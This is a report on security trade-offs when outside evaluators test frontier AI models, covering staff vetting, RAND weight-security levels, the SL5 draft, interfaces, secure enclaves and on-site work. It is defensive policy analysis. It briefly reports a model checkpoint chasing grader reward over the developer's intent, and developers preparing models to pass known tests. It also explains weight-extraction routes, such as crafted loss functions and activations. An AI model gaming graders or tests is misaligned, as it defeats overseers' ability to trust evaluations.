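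If a company can reject an evaluator's staff, it can exclude the people most likely to find problems. It could do this without inventing a security problem, because "confidentiality" is broad enough to cover a researcher who has criticised the company in public. Evaluators could also try to avoid rejections by nominating people they expect the company to like.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, has worked under a similar rule for decades. Under its standard agreement, it proposes each inspector by name, and the country can object. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency can refer the matter to its Board of Governors. Inspection can therefore still be useful when the inspected party can veto individuals, but the veto is open to abuse. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several of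 the agency's most experienced inspectors.

Transluce has less recourse than the IAEA. It can take a disagreement over its working conditions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee belongs to the organisation under examination, although Transluce calls it independent. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. A developer would find it harder to misuse the veto if Transluce also reported how many people OpenAI had rejected and why.

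### Can anyone screen by nationality?

When vetting staff, most employers can't prefer citizens over green-card holders, refugees or people granted asylum under US law, unless another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it. People on temporary visas lack that protection, although separate rules against discrimination by national origin still cover them. These laws are about employment, and it is less clear how they apply when a developer turns away someone who works for another organisation.

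Export rules can give a company a legal reason to treat foreigners differently. If someone in the US shows controlled technology to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export") and may require a licence. Green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum don't count as foreign for this purpose, so the rules give no reason to exclude them.

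The US appears to have no published rule in force that specifically requires a licence to show model weights to a foreign national. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of some models. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November.

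The government can still act against a single company overnight, as it did in summer 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its employees in the US, access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Two weeks later, the department exempted foreign staff at Anthropic and approved organisations from the rule on Mythos 5, according to a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

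As written, the June 12 order applied to every evaluator outside the US, including AISI, and to foreign staff at American evaluators. It also applied to people who only query a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described this as a break with three advisory opinions in which the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. A court could still narrow those powers, but for now any developer has to plan for the possibility of a similar order.

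Even without an order, a model's output can be controlled technology. The risk is highest in tests for weapons-related abilities, where evaluators try to get such material out of a model with fewer safeguards. Just Security recommends that companies record the inputs and outputs of their internal models, and keep some foreign employees away from certain chemical, biological and nuclear tests. It singles out Chinese nationals because the government's policy is to refuse them licences for weapons-related technical data. The same reasoning would apply to an outside evaluator's staff. For other work, Just Security prefers to judge people by their contacts and conduct.

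### How developers vet their own employees

It would be easy to assume that developers check their own employees more carefully than evaluators check theirs. There isn't enough public evidence to show it. Just Security describes what developers should do, in three tiers:

- Most employees need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- Anyone who queries unreleased models, or tests them for biological or cyber risks, needs a review of their foreign contacts.
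- The few people who could move the weights or disable the safeguards need much closer scrutiny. For the most sensitive jobs, this could include a detailed questionnaire, checks on finances and continuous vetting.

Most outside evaluators do middle-tier work. By that tier's standard, NIST's review of foreign associates was adequate in 2023, but its checks on Americans were not. AISI's minimum for its misuse red team is also too low, while DV for the chemical and biological job goes well beyond what the tier requires.

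Developers might fall short too. The article urges them to adopt written plans for controlling foreign employees' access, as defence contractors have done for decades, which suggests that some developers don't have such plans. Showing a gap between developers and evaluators would require comparing the checks that OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own testers with those that METR or Apollo Research runs on people doing the same work.

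A developer can watch what its own employees do on its machines for years, but it may know an evaluator's staff for only a few weeks. Stricter vetting beforehand can't make up for that difference, which is a reason to limit what the evaluator's staff can access and to log what they do.

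## What do published security levels say about who may touch the weights?

The best-known security levels give fewer people access to the weights as protection rises, and from SL4 upwards they exclude third parties. They don't prevent outsiders from testing a model whose weights stay on the developer's servers. But the two main documents have no specific rules for organisations that evaluate models, so a developer has to decide how the levels apply to evaluators.

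### Five kinds of attacker, five levels

RAND (2024) set out the security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, and each security level is meant to stop one more class.

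| Level | Attacks it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
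| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in one class because defending against each costs about the same. An insider has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but starts with access.

The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only SL1 security. They gave amateurs and lone professionals at most a 20% chance of getting help from staff through bribes or persuasion, but gave crime syndicates and ordinary state operations a 60% to 80% chance. These are rough averages, and opinions varied a lot on methods that involve people rather than computers.

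### What each level requires

RAND describes the levels as benchmarks, not a formal standard, so no developer has to follow them. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Who may reach the weights | Staff checks | Where copies may be | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | Basic security training | Mainly with ordinary cloud providers | No rule on access to weights |
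| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | Regular training and phishing drills | On servers, never on laptops | Security reviews of suppliers; a log of visitors to data centres |
| SL3 | Up to 100 people through a system that limits output, 50 on an isolated network and 20 who can make copies | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with access | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | No "third-party service" has access; suppliers who could reach sensitive material need security to match the developer's |
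| SL4 | As SL3, but no one person or pair can physically reach the machines without further approval | Monitoring on the model of the US programme for nuclear weapons staff; occasional integrity tests | Physically separate systems, with hardware that limits how much data leaves | No access to the weights or the protected system |
| SL5 | As SL4, but nobody works alone | As SL4, plus physical protection and counterintelligence support | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices | As SL4 |

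At SL2, RAND recommends that developers confine all copies of the weights to "a limited number of access-controlled and monitored ...". At SL3, where insiders become part of the threat, it adds that "reducing the number of people with authorized access to the weights" is critical. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

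The number of people with access matters less if they can't easily copy the weights. One of the SL3 designs lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits each of them to one gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs a tenth of the file or less, because compressed or partial copies can still work well. A tenth of a one-terabyte model is 100 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take that much, two people from an evaluator about four years, and all 50 account holders together only two months.

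Fifty full quotas would also let out data equal to about 60% of the model's size in a year. The same passage suggests a total limit of less than 1%, so a developer that copied the example quotas without checking the total could end up with much weaker protection than intended.

### Does "third party" include an evaluator?

The SL3 rule that no "third-party service" may have access to the weights could refer to software services or to any outside company. RAND allows SL3 weights on a dedicated cloud network, so the rule can't mean that weights never sit on another company's premises. The SL4 rule is clearer, because it says that "third parties are never allowed access to weights or the protected setup". An evaluator is a third party on any normal reading.

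Even so, the report calls for developers to bring in some outsiders. From SL2 upwards, an accredited outside organisation has to test the developer's defences. At SL3, an elite external team gets employee credentials, the system's design and code, and any further access it needs to test another part of the system. These teams look for ways to steal the weights, not for dangerous behaviour by the model. But it would be odd for a developer to trust outsiders with the details of its defences and refuse on principle to let any outsider study the model.

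The SL3 rule on suppliers could affect evaluators more than the rule on weights. The supplier rule covers anyone in the supply chain whose staff or services could access any sensitive material. If an evaluator counts as a supplier, an SL3 developer shouldn't give it confidential test reports unless the evaluator's security is as good as the developer's, a condition few small evaluators could meet.

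### The draft standard for SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The group's first draft requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrate on what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips.

The draft keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. It sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and even employees at the second-highest level, needs a constant escort from someone at the top level, and the developer must log what they do.

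Thiergart and colleagues set rules for vendors, hardware suppliers and outside software developers, but not for people who evaluate or audit models. The escort rule seems to let an evaluator visit. Several other rules would make the visit less useful, or force evaluators to change how they work:

- An evaluator couldn't query a protected model over the internet, because the network has no outside connections. Even the simplest black-box test would have to take place in a protected room.
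- The developer would have to screen all data from outside, including prompts and evaluation data, for attacks on the model. Attempts to get round a model's safeguards count as attacks, so the screening should stop many of an evaluator's tests until a person reviews them.
- To save bandwidth, the draft suggests removing the model's "thinking tokens" before an answer leaves the enclave. This is only an example, but the chain of thought is among the first things evaluators ask for.
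- Work on the model's internals has to happen inside the enclave, where nobody may write code interactively. The developer must test and digitally sign every program before it runs there.
- From the third sensitivity level up, people accept restrictions on second jobs. An evaluator's staff often work for several competing developers.

The last rule would affect evaluators only if a developer gave the evaluators' staff sensitivity levels. That would be a natural step, since the draft does this for outside software developers.

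These restrictions would apply to the models that outsiders may have most reason to examine. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, which would get much of a model's value from using it internally. Customers might never see such a model, so evaluators could be the only outsiders able to find a problem with it.

The draft is less strict than RAND's benchmarks about how often people are rescreened. It requires new background checks every 13 months for people at the top level, while RAND recommends them every six months as early as SL3. Continuous monitoring may make up for some of the difference. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to stop the most capable states, and they haven't settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens, which would be an immediate problem for a British evaluator.

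The RAND report and the SL5 draft lack rules for evaluators, although staff of one evaluator, Irregular, worked on both. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and two of his colleagues contributed to the SL5 draft. Both documents are about stopping theft, and neither assesses how much outside testing a developer should allow.

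### Knowledge that leaves without the weights

Rules about weights do little to stop someone from reconstructing a model's capabilities from know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this know-how, or "algorithmic insights". A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some are so simple that an employee could give them away in a conversation or by leaving a screen visible.

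The experts consulted gave the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It is one of the most valuable ideas in the field, and someone could have leaked it by being overheard on a phone call.

Such ideas can save a rival a lot of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that acquired two years of progress at once could match a model's performance using about an eighth of the computing power.

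Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define a separate set of five levels for insights. If a developer thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights, it might reasonably protect the weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. The reverse makes less sense, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. Outside evaluation can work against this, because an assessor who interviews the training, safety and security teams may learn more about the whole system than most employees in any one of them. The developer could give each assessor a narrower subject, but assessors who can't compare findings may miss problems that involve more than one team.

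### What have developers promised?

In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models to anyone except Microsoft, its technology partner. Third parties used its most capable models through an interface, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The quoted passage doesn't mention evaluators, but the policy it describes would stop them from holding a copy while still letting them run tests. The passage is three years old, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's policy today.

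Developers also publish safety frameworks that describe how they will protect more dangerous models. RAND criticized such frameworks in 2024, citing Anthropic's and OpenAI's, though its criticism is also dated. It found that they often defined their levels by the attackers a model should be safe from but had no concrete plans for security measures.

OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and Google DeepMind's former security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, which shows that people responsible for security at the big developers take the idea seriously. Their involvement doesn't commit their companies to anything, and Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors to the draft don't necessarily endorse all of it.

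For evaluators, the wording of a security promise matters as much as the level. A developer that promised SL4 security for the weights "on our systems" could send a copy to someone with much weaker security without breaking that promise. A promise that covered every copy, wherever it was, would not allow this.

### A model is as secure as its weakest copy

If a developer protects a model at SL4 but gives a copy to an evaluator that has reached SL2, the model in effect has only SL2 protection, because a thief needs just one copy and can choose the easier target.

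RAND also warns about extra copies in general, saying that if a less secure one exists, someone can steal the weights even when security is otherwise comprehensive. Its experts gave ordinary state operations a better than 80% chance of getting closer to the weights through an extra copy, and crime syndicates a 40% to 60% chance. Those figures assume a victim with SL1 security, so the chances should be somewhat lower against an evaluator at SL2.

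To see how much the weaker copy matters, suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing the model from the developer and a 10% chance of stealing it from the evaluator (both numbers are invented). If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 11%. Perfect security at the developer would lower it only to 10%, while taking back the evaluator's copy would lower it to 1%.

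An evaluator would find it hard to close this gap itself. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so the evaluator would have to reach SL3 to protect the weights from its own staff. RAND suggests an SL3 organisation needs a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of its headcount if that is larger. For a nonprofit with 40 employees, that would be more than half the staff. SL4 requires a team of about 100. A government institute might get help from its country's security agencies, but most private evaluators couldn't.

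The argument is weaker if the developer is itself only at SL2, because the evaluator's copy then adds a second target of roughly the same difficulty but doesn't lower the security level. It is also weaker if the evaluator has an old or less capable model, since a thief would gain less, or if the evaluator deletes its copy after two weeks, since a thief would have less time.

### Holding a copy and running a test are different things

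The weakest-copy argument is a good reason not to send weights to evaluators, but it doesn't justify refusing outside tests, because a test on the developer's own servers doesn't create another copy. Developers and evaluators could avoid some confusion by treating who may hold the weights and who may run something on them as separate questions.

RAND's ban on third-party access at SL4 can't cover every use of a model, since customers are third parties too. RAND designed its levels with public interfaces in mind, including ones that let customers see log-probabilities and fine-tune a model. An evaluator could therefore do everything in AL1, and much of AL2, without breaking the rule.

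White-box work is harder to allow at SL3. At AL3, an evaluator can fine-tune a model towards any objective. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through code that accepts an arbitrary loss function (the formula that scores a model during training) and returns the score. For example, the engineer could write a formula whose score is the value of a single weight, then repeat this for the next one. Much of the popular software for studying a model's internals also fails to meet SL3, because it gives the user full access to the weights. A developer at SL3 would have to take these tools away from its own researchers as well, or restrict their use to an isolated room.

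RAND suggests narrower interfaces for such work. A researcher could send an input and get back the results from the model's final layer, or send gradients for that layer and get back gradients for the input. Only "trusted researchers" would have this access. The report doesn't address whether an outsider could be one, but the interface itself doesn't require the user to be an employee.

The evaluator could also write the test and have the developer run it. The SL5 draft would require employees to work in much the same way, submitting code for approval before it runs on the weights, so an evaluator would be at less of a disadvantage compared with them. But the developer would see each test before running it, which could make it easier to prepare the model to pass.

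The rule against holding copies may eventually need an exception. RAND expects SL5 to require organisations that run a model on their own premises to use sealed devices that can run or fine-tune the model but can't output its weights. An evaluator with such a device would have a copy in its building that its staff couldn't read. RAND knew of no working device of this kind in 2024.

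## Can evaluators test a model they cannot copy?

Evaluators can run most of the tests they want without a copy of the weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer evaluators a special interface, or let them log in to a machine that blocks downloads. It can also put the weights in a secure enclave, which is isolated hardware that lets people run code on data they cannot read or copy. But every test has to produce results that a thief could also use.

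| Arrangement | Tests it supports | Who must trust whom | What a thief could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built interface | Queries, log-probabilities, fine-tuning, selected activations | The evaluator trusts the developer not to keep its prompts or swap the model | Answers for distillation, some details of the model's design |
| Remote environment with no export | Almost any, including new methods | The evaluator trusts the developer, which can watch everything; the developer relies on its limits on output | Whatever people remember or photograph, small amounts of data |
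| Secure enclave | Queries so far; in principle, any code that both sides approve | Both trust the chip maker, the cloud provider and the approved code | Whatever results both sides agreed to release |

### An interface built for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues describe an interface that is broader than the one customers use and offers some grey-box and white-box tools without direct access to the weights. An evaluator might ask for the activations at one layer, which is a single stage of the model's calculation, and the developer's server would return only those numbers. The interface could also let the evaluator fine-tune the model.

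Apollo Research fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In one scenario involving a broken promise, a late version did what the grader would reward rather than what the developer wanted 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Evaluators need to fine-tune and query the model to run an experiment like this, but they don't need a copy of its weights.

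The developer has to decide which functions to offer, and a researcher who invents a new test may have to wait for someone to build the function it needs. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) noted that it was unclear which functions would help researchers most.

The evaluator also can't see which model is answering. A developer could have outsiders test a well-behaved version and sell a different one. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) suggest giving each version an ID that reveals nothing about its design. This would prevent honest mix-ups, but a dishonest developer could still attach the wrong ID unless the evaluator could check it cryptographically.

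An interface can't prevent distillation, because it has to return answers. Bucknall and colleagues think contracts could deter evaluators from using log-probabilities to work out a model's design, perhaps combined with software that detects the systematic queries such an attack needs.

### A remote machine with no way to export

In a no-export environment, evaluators log in to a computer that the developer controls and run their own code next to the model. They see the results on screen but can't download files or connect to the internet. They can try new methods without waiting for the developer to add a function. The developer still has to make sure the evaluators' code can't read out the weights, for example through a specially written loss function.

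Apollo Research wants a similar arrangement for "training-run assessments", in which outsiders would examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data and the developer's response to warning signs. Some of this work requires large numbers of raw chains of thought. MINT Research reports that Apollo would keep these on the developer's machines and limit how fast data could leave them.

A remote evaluator could copy data by photographing the screen. If each screen held 5,000 characters, photographing a one-terabyte weight file as text would take about 200 million pictures. Software that displayed the data as dense, fast-changing images would let the evaluator copy it much faster, so the developer would have to control what code can display. A description of a training method might fit in two photographs, which is one reason a developer may prefer evaluators to handle such documents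 on the developer's premises.

### How much data leaves in one interpretability test

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model recognises tests without saying so could train a probe. This is a simple formula that takes the activations from one layer and scores how strongly they suggest that the model recognises it is being tested. In this invented example, the model has 100 layers and a one-terabyte weight file. For every fragment of text, each layer produces 10,000 activations, which take up 20 kilobytes in total.

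| Step | What leaves the developer |
|---|---|
| The evaluator sends 2,000 prompts of 500 fragments each, half from tests and half from ordinary use | Nothing |
| The developer's server runs the model and selects the activations for the last fragment of each prompt, at one middle layer | Nothing |
| The interface returns the selected activations | 40 megabytes |
| The evaluator trains the probe on its own computers | Nothing |
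| The evaluator sends 1,000 new prompts to check the probe and gets their activations | 20 megabytes |

The whole test releases 60 megabytes, or 0.006% of the size of the weight file. That is well within the one-gigabyte monthly limit in RAND's example. If the developer ran the finished probe and returned only the 1,000 scores, the second release would shrink from 20 megabytes to about four kilobytes, and the total to about 40 megabytes. But the evaluator could then no longer search the second set of activations for patterns it hadn't expected.

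A careless interface could return the activations for every fragment at every layer. These would come to two terabytes for the first 2,000 prompts alone, twice the size of the weight file, and they could also reveal the weights. Much of a model's computation is multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to get a new list, *y* = *Wx*. If *x* has 10,000 entries, someone who sees both *x* and *y* for 10,000 sufficiently different examples can solve for *W*. Rounding errors and other steps in the calculation make this harder in practice, but a developer shouldn't assume that activations are harmless. The test above is much safer because it returns activations from only one layer, for only 3,000 fragments.

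### How a secure enclave works

With an interface or a remote machine, the developer controls the computer and can see what the evaluator does. An enclave is supposed to protect each side's secrets from the other and from the company that owns the computer.

The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It also signs a fingerprint of the enclave's software. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets outsiders check that the enclave is running the code they expect before they send it anything.

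Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can use this to run a test:

1. One side starts the enclave, which gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other special power.
2. Both sides check the attestation.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its prompts and test code, all over encrypted connections.
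4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

If neither the hardware nor the approved code has security flaws, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to work together to defeat the hardware protection. The output that the developer and the evaluator agree to release matters just as much. If they approve code that returns every answer in full, the enclave will release those answers, and the evaluator can train another model on them.

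*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building such guarantees into devices attached to AI chips, so that each side learns only the final result. The same devices could prove that certain automated tests ran at regular intervals during training.

### Two trials

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They ran the trial on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, using stand-ins for the real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test data was five rows from a biology dataset.

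With everyone on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The evaluator could not see the model's weights but could see its full design, which would be a problem if the design were secret. The trial showed that three organisations could follow the procedure, but it did not test the procedure against attempted theft, because nobody had a reason to steal GPT-2.

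The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in summer 2026. AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from MLCommons, a group that maintains AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report but published no score, according to MINT Research. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

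*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) stresses that the evaluator, AVERI, couldn't see Gemini's weights and Google couldn't see AVERI's prompts. The enclave's main benefit in this trial was to protect the prompts. AVERI only needed to query the model, so an ordinary interface would have kept the weights hidden too. The enclave would do more to prevent weight theft if evaluators ran their own code on the model's internals, or if someone other than the developer owned the computer.

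Even the protection for the prompts was incomplete. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the attestation. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm it matched the published source. These gaps put AVERI's secrets at greater risk than Google's weights.

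Google's trial also used a model that a thief would have had little reason to steal. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was over a year old and the cheapest in its family. Google might be less willing to put its best unreleased model in a new system.

The US government is also interested in the method. In March, NIST announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) that CAISI had agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined. The announcement does not name any model they will test.

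### Evaluators have secrets too

Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. An evaluator may want activations that the developer regards as sensitive, while the developer may want to watch the evaluator's work to check that the evaluator is following the rules.

Evaluators have good reasons to hide their tests. If the questions get into a model's training data, its score becomes a poor measure of what it can do. Some tests also contain dangerous information about subjects such as cyberattacks. And a developer that knows a test in detail could train its model to do well on that test alone. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests and ran their pollution controls properly only during them.

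Some developers promise certain customers that they won't retain prompts, but an evaluator may have no way to check whether they keep that promise. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

Hiding tests from the developer makes model theft harder to detect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers in the double-blind trials. A dishonest evaluator could use the same secrecy to collect answers for distillation, and the developer couldn't detect this by reading them. The developer could instead write a limit on the number or length of answers into the approved code. A limit of 10,000 answers would be plenty for many tests but of little use for distillation, since Anthropic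 counted more than 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns it reported.

Secrecy can make a test worse, too. After ARC (now METR) examined one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. A neutral third party that saw both sides' information might solve this, but developers would have to give up some control to it, and it would be another organisation that someone could hack.

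### Flaws, cost and delay

The record of enclaves outside AI evaluation is mixed. Meta built a system that processes WhatsApp messages in enclaves so that Meta can't read them. Before its launch, auditors found 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy protections, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). In some cases, the enclave loaded data that its fingerprint didn't cover, so an attacker could have tampered with that data without changing the attestation. Meta fixed all the severe problems, and Trail of Bits attributed them to Meta's implementation rather than to enclaves themselves. But Meta has far more engineers than most evaluators, so a smaller organisation would probably make similar mistakes.

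Enclaves also don't fully protect against someone with physical access to the chip. A developer worried about theft of its weights should therefore keep the machine in its own data centre or a trusted cloud provider's, not in the evaluator's office. This increases the risk to the evaluator's prompts, which are usually worth far less than the weights.

Model size is another obstacle. Google's trial ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips to hold its weights. The chips would have to encrypt the data they sent each other, and the timing of that traffic could still reveal something about the model's design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that enclaves for evaluation were one to four years away. It suggested that extending them to several chips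 might not be too difficult. However, it said it was unclear how well existing enclaves would withstand attack, and that developers might need new chips.

The computing overhead seems small. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, based on NVIDIA's figures for the H100, and say that legal agreements and code review take more effort. The time these take would matter a lot to an evaluator with only a week before release. If the evaluator changes its test halfway through, both sides have to review the new code.

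### Ordinary security controls

Many attackers don't need a flaw in a chip, because they can log in with someone else's password. Hurel and colleagues list controls for each type of risk, and several of them would help against the kinds of failure that have already happened:

- **Least privilege** gives each login only the access its work requires, which would probably have kept the Discord group out of Mythos Preview.
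- **Hardware security keys** are small devices that prove a user's identity and, like passkeys, don't work on a fake login page such as TA419's.
- **Logging and review of sessions** can reveal unusual activity, such as a large number of similar queries. An evaluator that wants to keep its prompts secret could let the developer log times and volumes but not content.
- **Expiring credentials** close an account on a set date, even if everyone has forgotten about it.
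- **A security check before access** lets the developer look for weaknesses in the evaluator's own systems, such as missing software updates or shared passwords.

The list also includes interfaces limited to one evaluation, contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards, and a ban on collecting outputs for distillation. A contract sets clear rules for an honest evaluator but won't stop a spy who has stolen the evaluator's login.

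Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for all the technical controls, and split responsibility for most of the others between developers and evaluators. They give no control to evaluators alone, even though an evaluator decides who can open the transcripts on its own computers. They don't rank the controls by cost or benefit. Least privilege and expiring credentials look like the best place to start, since a developer can apply both to its own accounts without new hardware or the evaluator's help. The security check is harder to apply because Hurel and colleagues don't say what an evaluator must do to pass it.

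## Does working inside the developer's offices lower the risk?

Working in the developer's offices probably makes it harder for a hacker to steal a model through an evaluator. But it also exposes evaluators to more of the developer's secrets, some by accident. On-site work is therefore safer than giving an evaluator the same access over the internet, but not necessarily safer than giving less access.

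### Why on-site access is easier to protect

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Jacob Charnock and seven co-authors published in September 2026, sets out the security argument for working in the developer's offices. A remote evaluator needs a login or key that works over the internet. Anyone who steals it can use it from anywhere, and leaked keys can stay valid for months.

An evaluator in the developer's offices can work on the developer's laptop, in a locked room, with an escort and with permissions that cover only the task. Someone who broke into the evaluator's own network would then find no credentials for the model. The developer can also log what the evaluator does and cut off access immediately.

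Other industries already work this way. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank has to provide a lockable office with workstations and read-only access to its systems. International nuclear inspectors go only to agreed points within a site, and the country's officials may accompany them. In patent cases, the owner of disputed software can put the source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices. The other side's experts read it there but can't copy it onto their own devices, and a log records every inspection. Patent cases are the closest to AI evaluation, because the experts often work on behalf of a competitor.

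Bank supervision also shows the limits of working on site. The OCC, the US regulator whose email an intruder was reading until February 2025, keeps examiners permanently on site at the largest American banks. This did not protect confidential information that had already reached the OCC's own email. An evaluator that works on site but writes its report on its own computers exposes any confidential information in the report to the same risk.

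On-site controls protect less against a dishonest evaluator. An escort might notice the evaluator photographing a screen, and logs might show that they opened files unrelated to the task. But a person in the building can get to know the staff and learn how the systems work together, which is harder remotely.

The risk to the weights depends partly on the limits the developer sets for its own employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers (who work on making models behave as intended). For some tests, this would include white-box access to versions of a model saved during training. If the developer's researchers can download those versions, so can an evaluator with the same permissions. The evaluator would also be subject to any limit on how much data each researcher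 can take out, which RAND advises for SL3.

### Secrets learned by accident

The same paper concedes that on-site evaluators will probably come across more sensitive information than remote ones. They may overhear conversations, and employees may tell them things in passing that they wouldn't put in a document, including worries they haven't raised with their managers. Some of this information, such as how an engineer improves an AI agent's performance, is hard to recognise as secret.

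The proposed remedies include seating evaluators away from unrelated work, comparing their activity with the agreed scope, and checking any material before it leaves the building. The developer's lawyers could review the evaluators' notes, or a third party could hold them in escrow. These measures should work well against someone who wants to take thousands of transcripts home, but evaluators could still leave with ideas they remember.

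Keeping evaluators away from staff would reduce what they learn by accident, but it would also remove much of the reason for having them on site, because employees know about gaps in safety systems that nobody has written down. Reviewing evaluators' notes has drawbacks too, since it shows the developer what criticism is coming and could make evaluators more careful about what they record.

### Do cooling-off periods help?

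A cooling-off period would stop an evaluator from moving straight to a rival developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects be less likely than the developer's own employees to carry secrets to a rival. Employees can often move directly to a competitor, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that would stop them.

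This is a reasonable comparison for one person changing jobs. An engineer who leaves after three years also knows far more than an evaluator who visited for six weeks. But evaluators can end up at a competitor without changing jobs. METR had someone inside Anthropic in March 2026 and people inside OpenAI that July. A ban on joining a rival wouldn't cover an evaluator whose employer sends them to assess the rival. The developer could insist that different people do each assessment, but few people are qualified, and the two groups would still be colleagues.

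California's law might also make it hard to enforce a cooling-off period against an evaluator's staff. Paying them while they wait might help, but a small nonprofit would struggle to afford it.

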